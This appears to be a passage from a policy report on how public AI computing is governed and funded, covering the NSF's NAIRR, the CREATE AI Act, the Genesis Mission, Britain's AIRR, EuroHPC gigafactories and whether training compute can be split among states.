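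The NSF also wanted the centre's leaders to come from one institution, with at most one other institution to fill a gap in skills, and it warned bidders against relying heavily on partners. By contrast, in 2022 it split the support work for ACCESS, its system for sharing supercomputers, among several teams. A single operator is easier to hold responsible, and the NSF will review the centre's operator after 24 months. But if that operator performs badly, the NSF will have no second team already doing the same work.

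The award comes to $7 million a year, about 3 percent of what the NSF's cyberinfrastructure office spent in fiscal 2025. That could pay for a good website and a capable staff, but the amount of computing they can offer will depend on other organizations' budgets.

### The CREATE AI Act

Congress still has not passed a law establishing NAIRR. In July 2023, members first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent, but the Senate version got no further than the Commerce Committee. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in the House in March 2025. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that the bill faced new difficulties under the Trump administration.

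The main governance question is whether the White House or the NSF should direct NAIRR. The 2025 bill gave much of the power to a steering subcommittee of agencies, chaired by the head of the White House science office. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), a rewritten text for the committee's June 2026 meeting, omits that subcommittee.

| | Bill of March 2025 | Substitute of June 2026 |
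|---|---|---|
| Start | The NSF must set up NAIRR within a year | The NSF's director sets it up if he or she finds the pilot successful |
| Direction | The steering subcommittee approves the operating plan, reviews the budget and guides allocation | The NSF's director, in coordination with an existing committee of agencies |
| Choice of operator | The NSF's programme office and the subcommittee | The NSF's director, after a competition with merit review |
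| Checks on performance | Yearly evaluation by the subcommittee and a periodic independent assessment | Yearly public reports by the operator |
| Money | Contributions from agencies and industry | Contributions, plus fees if the director wants them, with a free tier |

The case for the steering subcommittee is that other agencies own many of the machines and datasets NAIRR needs, and a White House official is better placed than the NSF to get them to contribute. The NSF has no more authority over those agencies than it had in the 1950s, and cannot order the Department of Energy to share a computer. But under the 2025 bill, the same White House official would have picked the subcommittee's members and could have removed them at a yearly review, so the other agencies would not have been much of a check on that official.

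The substitute would put the NSF, which already runs the pilot, in charge and move allocation further from the White House. But the NSF has had no confirmed director since April 2025, and the President fired the board that oversaw the director. Whoever is doing the director's job would decide whether the NSF's own pilot had succeeded. The substitute also drops the independent assessment, which seems a mistake because the operator would publish the only regular review of its own work.

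The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29 to 0 on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte argued that without NAIRR, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists endorsements from an engineers' association and an industry council. Four senators from both parties had introduced a Senate version on 29 April, according to MeriTalk. The bill expires if Congress does not pass it by the end of December.

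Even if the bill passes, it may change little at first, because the substitute authorises no sum of money. NAIRR would have a permanent legal basis but no assured budget. Any researcher, teacher or student in the United States, whatever their nationality, would be eligible to use it through a university, a nonprofit or certain other bodies. Only the operator's staff would need to be citizens, nationals or permanent residents.

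### What donors get to decide

Companies have a larger role in public AI computing than they had in the NSF's supercomputer centres. NAIRR has over 25 private partners. Industry had committed $2.5 billion to Genesis by November 2026 (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). In July, members of the Genesis consortium had committed over $800 million. Much of this support is in kind. Google, for example, offered $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models (AIP, *The Week of July 27, 2026*, 2026).

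Donations arrive faster than a government can buy a machine, and they can include access to privately owned models that no agency could build. The company also pays to replace its hardware, which is expensive because machines go out of date in a few years.

The value of a donation is harder to measure. A company announces cloud credits at their list price, but they cost the company less to provide, especially if the machines would otherwise be idle. The credits can also be spent only on that company's services, so a laboratory that builds its software around those services may have to pay for them later.

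Donors also gain some influence over allocation. This hardly matters for a chemist who wants to model a protein, but it could matter for research under one of NAIRR's four goals, advancing AI "interpretability, security, and trust", because some of that work looks for faults in the donors' own models. A company that helps to allocate the credits could discourage a project that might embarrass it, though there is no public evidence that any donor has done so. A simple protection would be to let the NSF's reviewers alone decide requests to study donors' models.

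Gifts can also vary from year to year, as computer vendors' gifts to the NSF's centres did in the early 1990s. The 1995 task force advised the NSF to pay at least half of the centres' costs. Genesis appears to meet that test, since federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. But that money also covers research projects, so companies may be providing a much larger share of the computing than of the total funding.

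NAIRR's supporters want to reduce researchers' dependence on large companies, but the House bill would leave NAIRR relying partly on those companies' gifts.

### Do the hubs favour states that already have money?

In July 2026 the NSF published the rules for regional hubs in solicitation 26-513, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026). The agency expects to make about ten awards a year, typically of $4 million to $12 million each over five years, with only one award per state or multi-state region.

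The NSF will pay for system administrators, cybersecurity specialists, people who help scientists use the machines, training for teachers, and running the consortium. It will not pay for computing, data, software, storage, networks or cloud services. The consortium has to raise that money from universities, companies, philanthropies and state or local governments, and show that it has or is acquiring resources that will last the full five years. Each consortium writes its own rules for allocating computing time.

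A good argument for this division of costs is that remote access alone does little for a small college without expert staff, and the hubs would pay for such staff. Even the smallest typical award, $800,000 a year, would cover about five people at $160,000 each. The NSF also asks how each hub will serve smaller institutions, including community and technical colleges.

New York and California have started from very different positions. Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in January 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money, up to $275 million of it from New York State. Its founding members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems, which share computing at the University at Buffalo. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium's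 first task is to report to the legislature, and the CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

A New York consortium could therefore meet the NSF's hardest requirement with machines it already has. Even the largest typical grant would add only about 3 percent to Empire AI's original budget, but getting it would cost the consortium almost nothing. A consortium in a state whose legislature and donors have provided nothing could not win a full award.

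The NSF also expects to give larger awards to hubs with more resources and more users, but the awards vary much less than the sums that states can raise. Suppose one consortium raises $200 million and receives $12 million, while another raises $5 million and receives $4 million. The richer one gets three times as much, but it receives 6 cents for each dollar raised, compared with 80 cents for the poorer one. The scheme is fairly generous to a poor consortium that qualifies, so the main obstacle is raising the first few million dollars.

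Timing will probably also help the better-prepared states. The NSF gave applicants just over three months before the first deadline, which suits consortia that already exist. OSRD's preference for contractors who were ready to start had a similar effect in the 1940s. Later rounds follow every November, but the NSF has about $100 million for the programme, which ten awards averaging $10 million would use up.

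Three of the rules work the other way. A rich state can win only one award, however many strong universities it has. Small states can apply together. States that aren't ready can ask for planning grants, although they can't use those to buy a computer either.

The limit of one award per state distributes control nationally but centralises it within each state. Rival universities have to agree on one consortium, because if two consortia from the same state compete, the loser gets nothing from the NSF. The limit avoids several small and costly clusters in one state, but a researcher on bad terms with the state's leading university may have no other hub to try.

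The NSF could reduce poorer states' disadvantage by paying for a modest first machine in states that have none. Its institutional grants of the 1960s similarly favoured small recipients. EPSCoR can already pay for equipment, and the hub rules let consortia draw on "other sources" of funding, so the NSF could make clear that EPSCoR money counts as one of these sources.

### Who commands the Genesis Mission

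President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, as McKenzie (2025) reported the next day. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) sets out who decides what:

- Leadership. The Secretary of Energy carries out the mission and may choose a senior political appointee to run it from day to day. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, has that job. The President's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies.
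- Problems. The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, in fields including biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and computer chips. The science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies. The Secretary updates it every year, partly to match the administration's priorities.
- Computing. The Secretary operates a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, AI models and federal data. Participating agencies must use it for research on the listed challenges.
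- Users. The Secretary sets procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of anyone who wants access.
- Results. The Secretary sets policies on the ownership, licensing and commercial use of inventions, including those that come from experiments directed by AI.
- Reports. The Secretary reports every year to the President, through the science adviser and the budget director.

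This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, as Truman wanted in 1947. A full-time official who answers to the President runs the programme, and no board of university presidents awards money to its own members. The order gives outside scientists no formal part in choosing the problems. The department used merit review to choose among proposals, so scientists do influence who works on the problems that officials have already picked.

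The Genesis order requires no report to Congress or the public. Congress can still question the people in charge, as it did when Gil testified to the House Science Committee in December 2025, but it has to take the initiative. S. 1850, the 1946 bill, would have required the foundation to tell Congress every quarter about each exception to its patent rules. The Genesis order leaves decisions about who owns inventions entirely to the Secretary.

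The order also sets no criteria for vetting and gives no right of appeal, so a university researcher can't know in advance what might count against an application. A laboratory that handles nuclear weapons data has good reason to check who logs in, but the uncertainty matters particularly for foreign students and scientists. In July the House passed a defence bill that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of the department's laboratories. NAIRR's proposed rule would be much easier to satisfy, because it covers anyone based in the United States at an eligible institution.

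### What Genesis has built and who can use it

The Department of Energy started by funding AI projects largely at its own national laboratories, announcing $320 million in December 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). University researchers got their first large opportunity in July 2026, when the department chose 278 projects from the biggest response to a funding call in its history. Gil told Axios that the response was two and a half times as large as the next largest (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

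Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). In all, 142 universities are taking part. One nuclear energy project gets $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the money, so the others average less than $1 million each.

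In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. Six of the nine larger projects whose leaders are easiest to compare are at universities, including MIT, Harvard and the University of Washington, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department also started a graduate fellowship with research at the national laboratories and with companies, according to its *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026).

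The platform exists, and project winners can use its AI models, software and computing. It mostly connects machines that the department and its partners already had. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that Gil himself has pointed to a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. The order does not set what share of the laboratories' computers Genesis may use. Established programmes for outside scientists, such as INCITE, use the same machines and already have more applicants than they can serve.

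University researchers therefore have substantial access to Genesis if their work fits the list. A team that wants to use AI to design a rare-earth extraction process has a good chance of finding a competition it can enter. A team that studies how children learn to read, or why an AI model gives false answers, may not find one and would then have to look to NAIRR, a hub or another agency.

### The arguments over a national mission

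CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* justifies the programme's ambition by pointing to China, which it describes as matching, and in some areas outpacing, the United States in scientific publications, advanced research facilities, talent and AI tools for discovery. China is also advancing in fields such as battery chemistry and nuclear energy. A single mission can move quickly because the department already has the laboratories, staff and computers, and it can combine data that different agencies would otherwise keep apart. These are solid advantages for large problems that many people agree on, such as making fusion power work.

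The main objection to Genesis is that it could displace other federal research. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of federal research, not a substitute for other agencies' work. The danger is greatest if Genesis grows while the other agencies shrink. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

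Genesis may also make other funders less independent. The order calls on the science adviser to help agencies align their AI programmes with the mission and avoid duplication. The NSF has joined, and Ashley Atkins, deputy director of NAIRR's operations centre, says the centre is aligned with Genesis. That may just mean that researchers hear about both schemes. But if the NSF began to judge requests by Genesis's list of priorities, researchers turned down by one programme would have a worse chance with the other.

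### The money for 2027

About 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion to Genesis, according to Wilkinson, though AIP counted 20 agencies in July. The agencies have not necessarily spent what they committed. The Defense Department said in July that it was on track to provide over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, but Congress had not yet approved the 2027 money.

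The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to Wilkinson. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would cap funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The department is funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil says a lack of money is limiting the mission's impact.

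The draft ceiling for Genesis is still about 67 times what the NAIRR operations centre will receive in a year. The two sums pay for different things, since Genesis funds research and the centre only connects people to resources. But the NSF schemes are also more exposed to cuts, because both the centre and the hubs depend on the availability of funds at an agency whose budget the administration wants to reduce by 55 percent.

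Gil wants Congress to write Genesis into law, because he expects it to take a decade and a later President could revoke the order. This already happened to NAIRR, when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The pilot continued, and his administration's AI Action Plan endorsed it that July. By then NAIRR had users in most states and bipartisan sponsors in Congress, neither of which required an executive order.

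## How do Britain and the European Union run public AI computing?

Britain and the European Union give researchers free time on AI supercomputers, but they divide control differently. In Britain, the government and its main research funding agency make nearly all the decisions, and universities run the machines. In the EU, the Union and its member states share costs, votes and machine time, and they now plan to buy a large amount of computing from companies instead of owning the machines.

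### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on machines at two universities. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Cambridge runs Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. University of Cambridge's *Dawn* lists a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, as well. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, takes applications by several routes, which measure time in GPU hours (one accelerator working for one hour):

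- Gateway is for first-time users and for testing software. Startup Networks' *Access to Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* gives the limit as 10,000 GPU hours within three months, which is like having four or five accelerators running day and night.
- Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized companies.
- AI Open Access is for large projects, which can ask for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours over six or twelve months. Its latest call closed on 17 July 2026.
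- Innovator, whose call closed in January 2026, chose some of its winners partly by lot.

Startup Mag reports that assessors for the Innovator lottery sorted requests into tiers, and the top tier had first claim on the hours. Middle-tier requests that met a minimum standard could then enter a partial lottery for the remaining hours. This is a sensible way to handle proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank, and it leaves officials less room to favour anybody in the middle group. But UKRI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology still made the final decisions.

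The share of computing time that goes to government priorities is hard to estimate because UKRI defines its access routes by type of applicant and size of request, whereas the US Department of Energy gives each route a rough share of the machine. The best guide is AI Open Access, which is open only to work in line with the government's "AI for Science" priorities. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists these as materials, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven research. The notice for the route, *AI open access call*, offered up to 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. The full share is probably higher, since small companies can also apply to a separate "Sovereign AI" computing offer.

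AI Open Access has two drawbacks for academics. The leader of a university project must be a lecturer or equivalent, which rules out most postdoctoral researchers. The award also includes no money, so a team that needs to hire someone must win a separate grant. American researchers called this "double jeopardy" in the 1990s.

The British government has committed £1 billion to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, according to an OECD policy listing, *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). If the starting point is roughly the size of Isambard-AI, a twentyfold expansion means about 109,000 accelerators of the same power. The EU estimates that a site of about that size would cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The British target therefore seems to depend on chips becoming much cheaper for the same performance, or on someone else paying part of the cost.

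### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 the British government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the country's first exascale computer, a machine that can do a billion billion calculations a second, about 36 times the peak speed of ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. The new machine was due to start in 2025, and the university spent £31 million on a new wing to house it, according to DatacenterDynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*.

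On 2 August 2024, four weeks after taking office, the Labour government cancelled the £800 million Edinburgh supercomputer and a related £500 million fund, as Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024) reported. Ministers said they faced "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". The Conservatives replied that they had fully funded the supercomputer, according to The Stack's *Labour does a Scottish supercomputer U-turn*. The two sides may have meant different things by "funded", because a government can announce and plan a project without giving a department the money for later years.

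Ten months later, in June 2025, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, restored up to £750 million in her spending review. Construction started in June 2026 and the site should be ready in autumn 2027, according to *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. UKRI will own the machine and Edinburgh will host it.

The ten-month gap turned into a delay of about two years, though some of that might have happened without the cancellation because big computers are often late. In 1957 Stanford could seek funding for its particle accelerator from three federal agencies, but Edinburgh had only one possible funder for its £800 million machine, so its vice-chancellor lobbied politicians to reverse the cancellation.

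There is a good argument for letting one government decide. A newly elected government must be able to stop spending it thinks the country can't afford, and the British government also restored the Edinburgh project with a single decision. The problem arose because the university had started building based on an announcement. A contract with a cancellation payment would still have let the government cancel, but it would have had to count the university's £31 million as a cost of doing so.

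### How EuroHPC divides control

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). It had deployed 12 by July 2026, including JUPITER in Germany, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU can contribute up to €4.1 billion to its work, and the participating countries must contribute at least as much.

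In January 2026 the EU's governments gave EuroHPC a further task, supporting "AI gigafactories", which are sites several times larger than its biggest supercomputer. Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets out who pays for a gigafactory and who controls what:

- Cost. The Union covers up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more countries at least match that. A consortium, made up mainly of companies and investors, pays for everything else, including the running costs.
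- Ownership. If the Union pays towards the equipment, EuroHPC owns a corresponding part of it for at least five years. The Union can instead promise to buy computing time of the same value, in which case it owns nothing.
- Machine time. The Union and each country get time in proportion to what they pay. The Union's time is free for public bodies, for certain EU-funded research and for innovation by small companies. EuroHPC can also give some of it to European projects that build open AI models, which it would choose by competition.
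- Votes. The Union holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board. To choose a consortium, the board needs the Union's agreement and that of at least 55 percent of the member states taking part, which must have at least 65 percent of those states' population.
- Oversight. The European Commission and the countries that pay for a gigafactory sit on a public body attached to it. The consortium manages the site, but it needs the body's approval for major changes of ownership or purpose and for sensitive deals with users outside the EU.

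When the board makes decisions about a gigafactory's public body, the countries' half of the votes is split according to how much each has paid, and a decision needs 75 percent of all votes. The Union can therefore block a decision on its own, and so can any country that supplied more than half of the national money. This protects the funders but gives them many opportunities to delay decisions.

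### Where the AI Factories went

Before the gigafactories, EuroHPC was already running a smaller scheme, the AI Factories. Each one combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies and researchers use it. The call for proposals had its first deadline in November 2024 and stayed open until the end of 2025, according to EUbusiness. EuroHPC is now setting up 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Spain and Poland.

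A country that can't afford its share of a supercomputer can apply for an AI Factory Antenna, which gives users local help and a link to an AI Factory elsewhere. There are 13 Antennas, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Factories Antennas call* (2025) set aside €70 million for them, up to €5 million each, to cover at most half of each one's costs. Small American colleges lacked this kind of local help with the NSF's machines.

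Requiring matching funds spreads the machines out, but unlike the formula in S. 1850, it favours places that can pay. The poorest countries are therefore more likely to get an antenna instead of a machine.

### The gigafactories in late 2026

EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for up to seven projects of two sizes, and measure capacity against Nvidia's H100 chip:

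| | Medium (up to four projects) | Large (up to three projects) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, minimum size | 25,000 accelerators | 40,000 accelerators |
| EU money for each project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Second phase, minimum size | 75,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
| Further EU money for each project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

A medium gigafactory could open at about the size of Europe's existing JUPITER machine, which has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. Expansion to full size depends on money that nobody has approved. The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase, but the other €4 billion has to come from its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

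EuroHPC chose to buy computing time rather than own the equipment. The Union and the countries will pay in instalments over perhaps five years, and the consortium has to raise the money to build. If the countries only match the Union's payments, the two together can't pay more than 34 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. They will probably get less than 34 percent of the machine's time, because the price of an hour also has to cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit. To qualify for the full €1 billion, a large project has to spend at least €5.9 billion on computing equipment.

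This way, the public doesn't end up owning hardware that will be out of date in a few years, and the consortium bears the risk that the rest of the capacity goes unsold. But the consortium also needs large customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the most likely ones are the global cloud companies whose dominance in Europe the plan is supposed to reduce. The tender lets such customers run their part of a gigafactory without meeting all its conditions on European control, although the site must still screen their users.

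Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none. Bidders for a contract this size rarely submit three weeks early, so this is not strong evidence of a lack of interest. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline for medium projects later moved to 4 February 2027 so that countries could finish their budget procedures. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), the deadline for large projects moved at the end of November to 30 December, to give bidders more time.

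The delay over national budgets follows from the rules, which require a country to commit its money before the call opens, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. A country that hasn't passed its 2026 budget can make a provisional commitment, but has to confirm it six weeks before bids close. A late budget in one country can therefore hold up bidders in others. Ten governments, including those of France, Germany, Poland and Spain, had also recorded concerns in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), though they did not block the regulation. Eighteen countries had joined the purchase when the call opened, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Its list does not include Austria or the Netherlands, two of the ten that had recorded concerns.

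Countries can also share a gigafactory, which helps small countries. Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia and three other firms plan to bid for one with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). At least one site would have to reach 75,000 accelerators.

### Control or money?

| | Britain | European Union |
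|---|---|---|
| Speed | Edinburgh: announced in 2023, site ready in autumn 2027 | Gigafactories: planned in April 2025, in operation around late 2028 |
| Scale today | Isambard-AI, 5,448 accelerators | JUPITER, about 24,000 |
| Planned public money | £1 billion for the AIRR and up to £750 million for Edinburgh | Up to €5 billion from the EU for gigafactories, at least matched by countries |
| Spread | Bristol and Cambridge, with Edinburgh to follow | 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, 13 antennas, up to seven gigafactories |
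| Academic access | By competition: up to 10,000 GPU hours for any field, up to 1.4 million in priority fields | Free use of the Union's time for public universities, with no guaranteed amount |

European plans are much larger than Britain's, probably mostly because of the EU's population and the €20 billion or more that EuroHPC hopes to attract from private investors. The EU has about six and a half times Britain's population, and JUPITER is a little over four times as large as Isambard-AI. Britain's planned spending comes to about £25 a person. The EU and its members would spend about €22 a person if they put the full €10 billion into gigafactories, but they have promised only about a fifth of that money so far. These per-person figures leave out the EU's other supercomputers, so they don't show that Britain spends more overall.

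EuroHPC's machines are spread across regions mainly because of how they are controlled. The countries that pay for them want some at home, and they have votes. In Britain, no region has a vote on where the machines go, so a government with six times the money might still put them all in Bristol and Cambridge.

The form of control also explains much of the difference in speed, though neither side is always faster. Britain can start, stop or restart a project with one decision. The EU needed a new regulation, a joint purchasing agreement and money from 18 countries before it could invite bids. It would have needed most of these even to spend a much smaller sum.

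Academics have firmer rights to computing time in the EU, though Britain's offers to them are clearer. EU law makes the Union's share of computing time free for public bodies, and requires the governing board to step in if some groups of users get far less than their demand warrants. But universities will share that time with ministries and start-ups. UKRI can change its access routes and priority fields between calls, so the AIRR can adapt faster but is harder to rely on. In both places, the hours available depend on the budget.

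Shared control should make the gigafactories harder to cancel than the Edinburgh machine, because a country that drops out withdraws only its own money. That protection is much weaker for the second phase, because all seven projects depend on the same EU budget. If that budget doesn't include the €4 billion, every consortium will have to expand without EU money or stay at its first-phase size.

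## Can AI computing be divided up as grants are?

Kilgore's formula applied to money, which is easy to divide. If Congress splits a $1 million grant between two colleges, each can pay for half as many students, chemicals and months of work. Computing is just as easy to divide when a student needs four chips, but not when a team needs thousands at once to train a large model.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, each chip processes a different batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change to predict that text better. The chips then combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Link Budget for Learning* that companies normally train large models in one data centre because all the chips must exchange results after every batch.

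Ordinary training is impractical over slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Over home internet connections, each of its 235,000 updates would take about eight days, so the full training run would take about 5,000 years.

### Dividing 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a government buys 10,000 accelerators, and each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so together they do:

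10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

A simplified version of the 1946 rule would reserve a quarter of the 10,000 chips and divide them equally among the 50 states, giving each state 50. The government could instead divide all 10,000 among ten regional hubs or keep them in one machine.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

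| Division | Accelerators at each site | Operations per site in 100 days | Time for one site to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 290 days |
| Ten regional hubs | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| Equal state shares of a quarter | 50 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 160 years |

A small cluster can't make up the difference by running for longer, because training runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even the single machine would take slightly longer than that to reach 10²⁶.

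But 10²⁶ is a ceiling, and many of the Claude models used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets scores. One commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. So a 100-day run on the single machine would be in the range of some commercial models of 2026, though probably not the best ones.

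A university team with access to a public machine might still be unable to build a model like Claude. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and the team wouldn't have Anthropic's. It would also need computing for the experiments that come before a final training run.

The rule would damage the national machine less than the bottom row suggests. The remaining 7,500 chips could stay together and would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 13 months instead of nine and a half. The state clusters could still be useful. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet using about 6 × 10²² operations. Fifty chips could perform that many in 35 days.

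The government could divide the machine's time instead of its chips. Each state could take its half-percent share as 50 chips for 100 days or as all 10,000 chips for 12 hours. Both provide the same number of operations, but only the second lets a state's researchers run experiments that need 10,000 chips. The EU's gigafactories will share time this way among the countries that pay for them. A formula can therefore work for allocating computing time even where it would be wasteful to divide ownership of the chips by formula.

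Pooling can also reduce wasted computing time. A college that doesn't spend its grant in March can usually spend it in April, but an hour of idle computing can't be used later. If they share one machine, researchers in Ohio can use the hours that researchers in Idaho don't need that week.

### What academic researchers have and want

Most academic AI research runs on far fewer than 50 chips. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. At four GPUs each, a state's 50 chips would serve about 12 people at once and the full 10,000 would serve 2,500.

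Access to GPUs was very uneven. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop, while a Swiss respondent expected 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. An older survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which included people in industry, found that 15 of 229 respondents had access to about 86 percent of the GPUs.

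In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their institution's computing at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for chips, and 41 percent couldn't link several machines together for one job. This inability to link machines limits the size of the models they can train, and more chips wouldn't solve it without fast connections between them.

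What researchers do with the chips gives a rough guide to scale:

- One to eight chips are enough to adapt an existing model to a new task, run it, examine how it works internally, or train a small one. Most respondents did some of this, but only 17 percent trained language or vision models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.
- Tens to a few hundred chips let a team train models with several billion parameters and repeat the experiment with different methods. University clusters usually have a few hundred, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report. Researchers often try an idea on their laboratory's machines and then scale it up on campus.
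- Thousands of chips matter mainly for finding out whether a result still holds near commercial scale, or for training a large open model that other researchers can study.

These habits are a poor measure of need, because researchers design experiments to fit the GPUs they have. Most respondents said they would run more expensive experiments if they could. Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed a small sample, mostly PhD students, whom they recruited through social media and word of mouth. Still, academia does trail industry in producing leading models. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and academia apparently none, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

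Khandelwal and colleagues also tested how fast researchers could train models on the hardware they had. Training a model of a billion parameters on four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 with the best combination. Across the models they tested this way, tuning made training about four times as fast on average, so an expert who knows the settings can speed up a small college's training about as much as quadrupling its chips would. That supports the NSF's decision to have its regional hubs pay for staff, although tuning can't help a college that has no chips.

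### Training across distant sites

Researchers have found ways to train one model at several sites over ordinary long-distance connections. The best-known method, DiLoCo, comes from Google DeepMind and works like this:

1. Each site gets a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, up to 500 in the early tests.
3. It then sends out the total change in its copy, instead of the result of every step.
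4. A central program averages the changes, updates the model and sends it back to the sites.

In a newer version, each site sends one twenty-fourth of the model at every step while continuing to train, and the central program doesn't wait for slow or broken sites. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods over such links. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

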